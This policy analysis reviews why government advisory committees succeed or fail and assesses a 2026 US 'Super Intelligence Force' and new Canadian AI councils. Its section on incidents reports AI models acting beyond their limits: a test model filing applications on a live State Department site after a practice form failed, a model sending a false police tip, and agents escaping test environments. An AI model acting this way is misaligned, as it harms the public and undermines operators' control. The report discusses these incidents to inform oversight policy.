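The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the February order would reduce waste, increase accountability and promote innovation. A spokesman, Kush Desai, later told *Nature* that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during the Covid-19 pandemic. The White House told NPR that the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

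Some committees have probably outlived their purpose. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at the NIH who opposes the closures, accepts that some become "vestiges". The FDA said its arthritis committee, which it closed in August, had met infrequently in recent years. In the 1990s, agencies complained about committees that Congress would not let them close.

The White House did not explain to NPR why it had ended particular committees, and some of the reasons agencies gave are weak. The General Services Administration cited only the order when it closed its committee on government transparency, according to Government Executive. The agriculture department told a member of its fruit and vegetable committee that it was ending every committee the law did not require, then said that money was short. The committee had spent $81,000 the year before, mostly on travel, and the member said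 it would have met online. The labour department said its committee on employment statistics had completed its mission, although members were still helping to modernise the surveys behind the jobs figures.

The committee on infection control in hospitals had the clearest results. Between 1991 and its closure in March 2025, it made 540 recommendations, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put 90% of them into its guidelines. Hospitals rely on these guidelines for matters such as hand washing and isolating patients.

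Critics add that the committees were cheap and that their open meetings let outsiders follow what agencies were planning. The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. Officials reply that they have other sources of advice. NASA, which closed six of its 11 committees, points to the National Academies, whose surveys of researchers' priorities help the agency choose missions.

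Many of the critics are former members, who naturally value the work they did. The agencies' objections are better evidence that some of the closed committees were needed, because agencies answer to the president and had little to gain by defending a committee they did not need. They wanted to keep roughly 50 of those that closed. The state department, for example, wrote that it knew of no other group that could replace its council on American schools overseas. Redundancy explains some of the closures, but the administration has not shown that it explains most.

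### Eight explanations compared

Closures do not explain why sponsors ignore the advice of groups that finish their work. People who study or serve on advisory groups usually give one or more of eight explanations, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There was no crisis | Statistical tests on US commissions | Supported, in one field |
| The mandate was too broad | The same tests | Supported, with big exceptions |
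| Nobody had to act | Comparisons between committees | True of nearly all groups; follow-up matters more |
| The sponsor left office | Individual cases | Explains closures better than unused advice |
| The report came too late | Individual cases | Plausible but untested |
| The technology moved too fast | Individual cases | Plausible for technical detail, but untested |
| Opposed members agreed only on vague wording | Cases on both sides | Contradicted as a general rule |
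| The sponsor wanted to deflect pressure | Statistical tests in Britain and the US | Often the motive, but a poor predictor of failure |

#### Crisis and mandate

Jordan Tama's tests on 51 national security commissions support the first two explanations. He also attributes the failure of President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt to the lack of a crisis, although most of its members backed a detailed plan. In 1982, by contrast, the Social Security system was about to run short of money, and politicians from both parties needed the compromise that Alan Greenspan's panel offered. Tama thought the debt plan might still succeed if a real sense of crisis took hold, but Congress never enacted it.

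A crisis does not guarantee reform, as the Kerner Commission found after the Detroit riots. Glenn Hastedt, whose review appears in Holsti and colleagues' collection, suggests that the kind of crisis matters. A terrorist attack unites politicians behind a response, whereas the Iraq war divided them, so the Iraq Study Group had a harder task than the 9/11 Commission. If he is right, an AI accident that people blamed on one company might help a commission more than a long dispute over jobs would.

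In Britain, the Institute for Government (2025), a think tank, found that neither officials nor the public share a clear idea of what public inquiries are for. It noted that countries with better practice put more effort into defining an inquiry's purpose at the start. This judgement is based on experience rather than a statistical test, but it agrees with Tama's finding on the mandate.

The main exception is the 9/11 Commission, which scored highest of all the commissions Tama studied despite the handicaps of a broad mandate and a congressional sponsor. Its members overcame these by agreeing on a report and campaigning for a few large proposals. Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists of recommendations do better, but journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful, so a commission has to make clear which ones matter most. William Webster, a former FBI director, said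 his own less influential panel "didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention."

#### Nobody had to act

Lack of power to make a sponsor act cannot explain why some advisory groups succeed and others fail, because almost all of them lack it, including Brady's task force and the FDA's committees. Groups do differ in whether anyone keeps pressing the sponsor after the report. In Britain, only six of 68 inquiries since 1990 received dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. One of the six concerned failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The health department responded with an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, although a scandal that serious would have forced some response anyway.

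Commissioners can also press for their proposals themselves. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, told Tama that "we didn't make a big push", while the 9/11 commissioners kept lobbying with private money after their commission closed. Tama believes a commission also needs a champion in government, though one may appear only later, as Senator Lieberman did for Hart-Rudman. Nobody has isolated the effect of follow-up, and members may push hardest for proposals that already look likely to pass.

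A legal duty to reply is a weaker remedy, because British ministers have mostly used their replies to the Climate Change Committee to reject or sidestep its advice.

#### The sponsor left office

Advisory groups often end when the government changes. The change of government in 2025 largely explains the American closures that year, and it left the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon unfinished. A group's advice is more likely to survive than the group itself. Later presidents took up the main proposals of the Hart-Rudman Commission and the Iraq Study Group, and the national AI research resource has outlasted the president who ordered its pilot.

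All of these examples are famous or recent. A better test would compare many commissions, as Christensen and Hesstvedt propose in *The Political Dynamics of Expert Group Influence*, which looks at how often white papers by Norwegian governments of the left and right cite commissions that each side appointed over 50 years. A new government would ignore its rivals' commissions if they were party instruments, and cite them about as often as its own if they supplied neutral expertise. Nobody has published an equivalent study of technology panels.

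#### Late reports and fast technology

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported after the Dodd-Frank Act had passed, is the usual example of advice that came too late. But it also had a broad mandate, and its members split by party. In December 2010 an article from the Hoover Institution described the commission as "essentially disintegrating" because most members had refused to meet the legal deadline. The timing, the mandate and the party split could each explain the failure, and this case alone cannot show which mattered most. Advice that comes too late for one decision may still be in time for the next, as the Climate Change Committee's warnings about overheating buildings were.

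Technology can outpace a committee's technical advice, but the duties a committee recommends seem to age more slowly. The European Union's expert group on AI had little to offer on general-purpose models, and the British forum on AI in finance reported nine months before the release of ChatGPT. However, the 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted for decades, and the European group's advice on human oversight and record-keeping was still useful enough to enter the AI Act.

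The American AI groups that lapsed did so for political reasons. The National AI Advisory Committee, for example, had just approved new advice for the Trump administration, so its analysis was still current.

#### Opposed interests

People with opposed interests sometimes settle for vague wording. The European expert group replaced "red lines" with "critical concerns", and the House AI task force avoided the dispute over state laws. But more than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied issued unanimous final reports, and some of these made precise, contentious proposals, such as creating a director of national intelligence. According to Tama, commissioners agree because they spend dozens of hours together in private and know that a unanimous report will have more influence. Commissioners also usually gain nothing by dissenting, unlike legislators on ordinary committees, who can win publicity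 that way.

In Sweden, commissions of politicians from rival parties helped the parties agree on what the problem was, according to a summary by the research centre SNS. Governments have largely replaced them with inquiries by civil servants, and the researchers Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin suggest that this may only postpone the conflict until there is less time for analysis. In Germany, a commission on where to store nuclear waste brought together scientists, industry, unions and environmental groups. It agreed on detailed criteria for choosing a site, with 15 of its 16 voting members in favour, and parliament revised the law the next year.

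Germany's largest environmental organisation cast the dissenting vote, and the University of Oslo reports that the commission failed to win over the anti-nuclear movement. Agreement may be easier when the fiercest opponents stay away. Most of the civil liberties advocates Axon invited onto its ethics board declined.

The debt commission had the opposite problem, a specific plan without enough support. Twelve of its 18 members were serving in Congress, and Tama thinks respected former legislators would have found it easier to compromise. Serving legislators helped the Solarium Commission, but they were a minority of its members.

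#### Deflecting pressure

There is good evidence that politicians appoint inquiries to protect themselves. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) compared British issues that led to an inquiry with a random sample of those that did not, and found that the decision to appoint one depended strongly on avoiding blame in the short term, media attention and the government's popularity.

Critics say that an inquiry kicks a problem "into the long grass", where the public forgets it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested this by tracking media coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003. Coverage faded no faster when the government appointed an inquiry than when it did not.

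Both British studies concern inquiries into particular events, not panels that advise on future policy, and coverage can continue without any reform. Tama partly addresses the second problem by measuring changes in policy, and finds that crisis commissions do best. The motive for appointing a panel may matter more when nothing has gone wrong, since a minister who sets one up on a new technology to avoid a decision faces little pressure from the press to decide.

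### Which failures leave a record

Researchers know much more about some failures than others. The 14 members of the long Covid committee never met, so they left no minutes or advice to assess. Tama's data include only commissions that reported. Journalists and scholars also return to the same few prominent cases, such as the 9/11 Commission, which worked in conditions most panels never experience. Quiet successes are easy to miss too, so the bias runs in both directions.

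Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of AI advisory groups that records how each ended and what became of its advice. The tallies of the 2025 closures do not separate AI from other subjects. The closest work is the survey by Migineishvili and colleagues, which covers only American state governments.

Of the seven American AI bodies described earlier, the five temporary ones all finished and reported, while both standing bodies lapsed. Seven cases are too few to give a failure rate, and all were prominent enough to leave a record, so they may not be typical. But they suggest that an AI group is more likely to lapse if its sponsor expects it to continue than if it has one report to write.

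## How can one judge a new advisory group before it reports?

A new advisory group has no results to judge, but most of what seems to affect its chances of success is public within weeks of the announcement. Anyone can look up who appointed it, what questions it has to answer, when it is due to report and whether a law requires it to exist. The table lists nine checks based on the earlier research and cases.

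| Check | Finding behind it | How strong the finding is |
|---|---|---|
| Did a crisis prompt it? | Tama: US national security commissions had more effect after a crisis | Fairly strong, but from one country and one field |
| Can the sponsor act on the advice? | Tama: panels that the executive created did better than those Congress created | Fairly strong, with the same limits |
| Is the mandate narrow? | Tama: commissions with narrow mandates had more effect | Fairly strong, though the 9/11 Commission is a large exception |
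| Will it report before the decision? | The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported after the law had passed | Weak: single cases |
| Do its terms say who should act? | Dudley and colleagues: naming the sponsor department did not significantly help acceptance | Weak: mainly helps outsiders hold someone to a promise |
| Must the sponsor reply? | Dudley and colleagues: British ministers had to reply, and accepted 23% of climate advice | Good evidence that a reply duty is not enough |
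| Will someone follow up? | Elston and Zhang: departments reported carrying out 93.7% of accepted actions that the Treasury tracked | Moderate: departments marked their own work |
| Can it outlive its sponsor? | In 2025 US officials closed many committees that no law required | Strong on survival, but says nothing about influence |
| Do members disclose their interests? | Moffitt: fewer safety problems with drugs after advice from committees with few conflicts | Weak: a correlation, and about conflicts more than disclosure |

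Adding up the answers to the nine checks would be a mistake, because nobody has tested the checks together and they concern different outcomes. A crisis, the sponsor and the mandate affect whether a government adopts the advice. A legal basis affects whether the group survives, which matters little for a commission set up to write one report. A sponsor who wants a group to succeed has most control over the mandate and the follow-up, because a sponsor can't control whether a crisis occurs.

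### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the force on 4 October 2026, days after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The name follows his order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Most of the checks apply to the force because it has a charter, a deadline and a report to write, although it is not strictly an advisory group.

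Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and have no statutory authority or budget for this work, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

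The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also belong to the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. If Sacks has a vote but no full-time federal post, the task force might fall under FACA and have to open its meetings and publish minutes.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold counts the force's 120 days from that date, so its report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities would be due around 12 February 2027. The force also divided up its work at the meeting. A Chinese-language report, 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, lists three committees, under Michael, Kupor and Ferguson.

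| Task | Who leads it | Known progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system for AI companies to report incidents | Michael | No published protocol known |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | None known |
| Enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | None known, though the FTC was already investigating two companies |
| The accord with AI companies | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Deadlines for four goals |
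| Report on AI risks | PCAST, the president's science advisers | Commissioned on 15 October |
| Final report | Clayton | Due in February |

Clayton told CNBC on 20 October that recommendations would come out one after another, but would not promise a date.

The accord is the furthest along. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) committed to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of their most advanced AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign. The one-page document had no timetable, but the force's leaders and the companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December.

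#### The incidents

The reporting system had its first case before the force met. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. In another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

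The force's leaders replied that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted by Stan). No federal law backed the demand, although California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state.

On 16 October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An agent tricked by a hacker does not count, because somebody directed it. The visa applications fit the definition well. The document also covers near-misses, which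 are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

### What changes when officials are in charge

When officials lead an advisory group, the gap between advice and action is smaller than usual. Michael does not need a minister's permission to ask companies for reports. According to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, he threatened to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against companies that refuse. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that had escaped their testing environments.

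The same powers may discourage companies from reporting candidly. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A company that reports to Michael's committee gives evidence to a body whose enforcement committee Ferguson runs. American aviation dealt with a similar problem by having NASA, which does not license or punish pilots, collect confidential safety reports. The force could ask companies to report to NIST, which also cannot punish them.

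Official leadership also makes results harder to attribute. The agencies published their ten practices the day after the force first met, so they must have written most of the text before the force had a charter. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came out on 2 November, but it describes a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. The work it identifies as still to do includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Neither document resulted from the force's work, but its final report could easily list both as achievements, much as the National AI Advisory Committee did with measures that others had asked for first.

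Outsiders have some part in the process. Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, Fortune reported. PCAST gives outsiders a more formal role, but its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies signed the accord.

### How the force does on the checks

The force is better placed than most technology panels because its sponsor is the president and its members run agencies that can carry out some of its conclusions. It also has something close to a crisis to respond to. Besides the Anthropic incidents, OpenAI's models had compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions in several countries. Still, these events are much less severe than the disasters that prompted the most influential commissions, and public attention could move on by February.

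The mandate is very broad, but some parts are narrower than others. The incident-reporting system is probably the part most likely to produce a lasting result, because it is a narrow job with one official in charge and can start without a new law. The general report on risks and opportunities is the least likely, because it invites broad language that a president can welcome without doing anything.

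Mid-February is a good time for a report, since a new Congress will have been sitting for only a few weeks. But the report may contain nothing for Congress to take up. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account, and AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests the administration did not set out to write any.

No law requires anyone to answer the force's report. FACA would require a reply to the PCAST report if PCAST submits it to the president as a public report, but may not require one if PCAST only gives the text to the force.

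The force is weakest on its legal basis and on follow-up. Trump or his successor can dissolve it at any time. Its leaders will keep their official jobs after the 120 days, but nobody has publicly taken on tracking what happens to its recommendations. Congress gave the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI a firmer legal basis. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires that committee to meet at least every three months and sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for a report.

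### Canada's new councils

Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is closer to an ordinary advisory group. Prime Minister Mark Carney's office announced it on 2 October 2026, with 13 members. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former national security adviser Jody Thomas and several investors. According to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026), an article on the technology site BetaKit, the council will advise on how to develop the AI strategy that the government published in June, including faster adoption, "national champions" and computing infrastructure under Canadian control.

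The council's main strength is its sponsor, Prime Minister Mark Carney. He will "play an active role" in setting its agenda and will pay particular attention to subjects where departments' responsibilities overlap, according to The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). Advice on such subjects often fails because each department can say that the matter belongs to another, and a prime minister can settle which one is responsible.

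Carney's office also promises "independent, practical advice", which is harder to give when the person receiving it sets the agenda. Some members are also close to the government. Senator Thomas Pitfield used to be Carney's principal secretary, and Patrick Pichette runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency. These ties could help with implementation, since Pichette can act on some of the advice directly, but neither man is really an outsider.

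On most of the other checks, the council looks like the standing committees that tend to lapse. It has no crisis to respond to and no statute behind it, and its mandate ranges from data centres to protecting democracy. It also came after the strategy, which already included $2.3 billion in spending. The government promises in the strategy to review and update it, and a fixed date for that review would give the council a decision to advise on.

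The members' interests deserve a closer look than usual. Jordan Jacobs and Ajay Agrawal each co-founded a firm that invests in AI companies, and a policy of backing national champions could raise the value of their investments. Valérie Pisano runs Mila, a research institute that has been negotiating for federal money. People with this much experience of Canadian AI were likely to have such ties. Canada has no general statute like FACA, so the public will depend on the council to publish its advice and its members' interests voluntarily.

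The Canadian Press counts this as at least the fourth AI advisory council that Canada's Liberal government has appointed, and Agrawal and Pichette both also sat on the one-month task force of 2025. Agrawal then proposed "moonshot" projects that would lead to wider infrastructure, and Pichette wanted Canada to become the cheapest safe place in the world to run data centres. If the council recommends the same things in 2027, the government will have learned little, though it might be readier to act.

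On 19 November two ministers named the 14 members of an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture, an idea that came out of a summit in Banff in March. Members will rotate, and they come from industry, universities, Indigenous governance and civil society, according to BetaKit's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (2026). The council's subject is narrower than the national council's, and its members' interests are plain from their jobs. One works for a research lab at the games company Ubisoft and another represents music publishers, and the two may well disagree about how AI companies should use creative work. But the council is to advise both the government and the cultural sector, so it is unclear who has to act on its advice. It would do better with a deadline and a single question, such as what AI companies should pay for training on Canadian music and journalism.

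### Advice to the advisers

The fullest advice to the Super Intelligence Force came within days of its launch, from Vinh Nguyen at the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen expected Clayton to let the six signatories of the accord set up a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and polices its own members' rules. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the body that polices American stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen's five proposals aim to stop an AI version from failing:

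1. The companies should not define safety alone. A national laboratory or a similar research centre should put the security agencies' priorities to them, and civil society groups should nominate an organisation to do the same for harms such as those to children.
2. Membership should extend to banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. Members whose advice the companies reject could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer, and allies such as Britain should have a forum too.
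3. The force and the industry body should agree on how companies notify others of serious incidents.
4. They should deal with the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
5. They should keep competition with China in view.

The right to appeal is the plan's best idea, because it would leave a public record of advice that the companies refused. But the comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and the SEC approves its rules. AI companies could leave, or never join, as Microsoft and Amazon have shown with the accord. The bankers' voluntary rules on derivatives had the same weakness, and Congress took 16 years to replace them. Nguyen does say that the force will have to consider whether the government needs further powers over such a body, and without them the overseer could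 do little but complain.

In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) propose mandatory incident reporting, rewards for whistleblowers, a legal power to shut down dangerous computing in an emergency and a way to cut off foreign systems. They concede that a government could abuse the shutdown power, and would require strong evidence, review by the courts and Congress, and automatic expiry. Because the Super Intelligence Force cannot build all this in 120 days, they ask it to design the system and propose legislation. They make a sound argument for deciding before a crisis what would trigger emergency action. But taken together, their proposals resemble the national commission on AI's least successful recommendations, which asked for large sums and powerful new bodies. Mandatory incident reporting is the proposal most likely to be adopted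 on its own.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked for something smaller on 26 October. Its framework would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The request is precise and applies to few companies, so outsiders could easily see whether the force had taken it up. The companies would probably object that their answers would reveal research methods to competitors, but that is more a reason to keep the reports confidential than to require none.

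### What the checks cannot predict

The nine checks do not measure whether the advice is good. A group with a powerful sponsor and a tight mandate can recommend the wrong thing and see it adopted quickly. The checks also cannot predict what happens after the report. A serious AI accident in 2027 could turn a forgotten recommendation into law, as the September 11 attacks did with the Hart-Rudman Commission's proposal for a homeland security agency. A new director of national intelligence could also drop the project. The evidence comes mostly from panels of outsiders, so it is a less reliable guide to a task force of serving officials.

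Observers will be able to learn more from what the bodies do over the next few months than from any of their announcements.

| What to watch | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The accord, by the end of December 2026 | Companies name outside auditors who are free to publish | The deadline passes without names |
| Incident reporting, by February 2027 | A public protocol that defines incidents and sets time limits | Companies still decide when and how to disclose |
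| PCAST's risk report | It appears early enough for the force to use | It appears after the force has reported, or never |
| The force's report, about 12 February 2027 | Each recommendation has a responsible office and a date | General principles, or no public version |
| Canada's national council, during 2027 | The government publishes the advice and changes the strategy in response | Meetings stop, or another council replaces it |
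| Canada's culture council, during 2027 | Members agree on a proposal about payment or consent | Members rotate before the council has advised on anything |

The number of incidents companies report will be the easiest figure to misread. If the reporting system works, the number should rise at first, because companies will disclose incidents they used to keep to themselves. The delay between an incident and the report is a better measure. In the Philadelphia case the delay was more than two months, nearly all of it before Anthropic noticed what its model had done, so a rule requiring prompt reporting would have shortened it by only a few days.
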